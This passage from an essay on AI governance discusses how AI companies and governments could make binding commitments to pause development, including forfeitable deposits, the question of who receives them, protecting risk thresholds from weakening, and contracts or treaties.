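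A company could also leave a deposit that it loses if it breaks its promise. The deposit for a full pause would have to be vast. At the imagined loss of $2 billion a day, a $1 billion deposit would cover only half a day's delay. A company worth $1.5 trillion would have to pledge a fifth of its shares to offset a $300 billion loss. Deposits are more practical for small promises, such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the wait and a delay to its next training run. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors thought the delays expensive.

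Who receives a lost deposit also matters. If it went to a campaign for a pause, the campaign would profit when the company broke its word, and if it went to the treasury, the government would have a reason to allow the override. Cancelling pledged shares wouldn't punish the owners if the shares were newly issued, and would make everyone else's shares worth more if they weren't. Dividing the money equally among all citizens would avoid most of these problems.

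Finally, the threshold needs protection from revision, as do the definitions, the tests and the rules for choosing forecasters, since changing any of them can have the same effect. A designer could let stricter rules apply immediately but delay weaker ones. The delay can't be very long, because AI changes so fast. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, and a threshold that made sense at the start may be badly out of date. In three months they would grow by a factor of about 1.8, which is easier to tolerate. The designer could also forbid any weakening while the pooled forecast is within, say, three percentage points of the threshold.

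A company can bind itself more firmly by putting these rules in a contract with an outside body that can sue. A legislature can't bind itself this way, because the next one can repeal the law. A treaty can slow the repeal, and would also involve other governments that want the commitment to survive.
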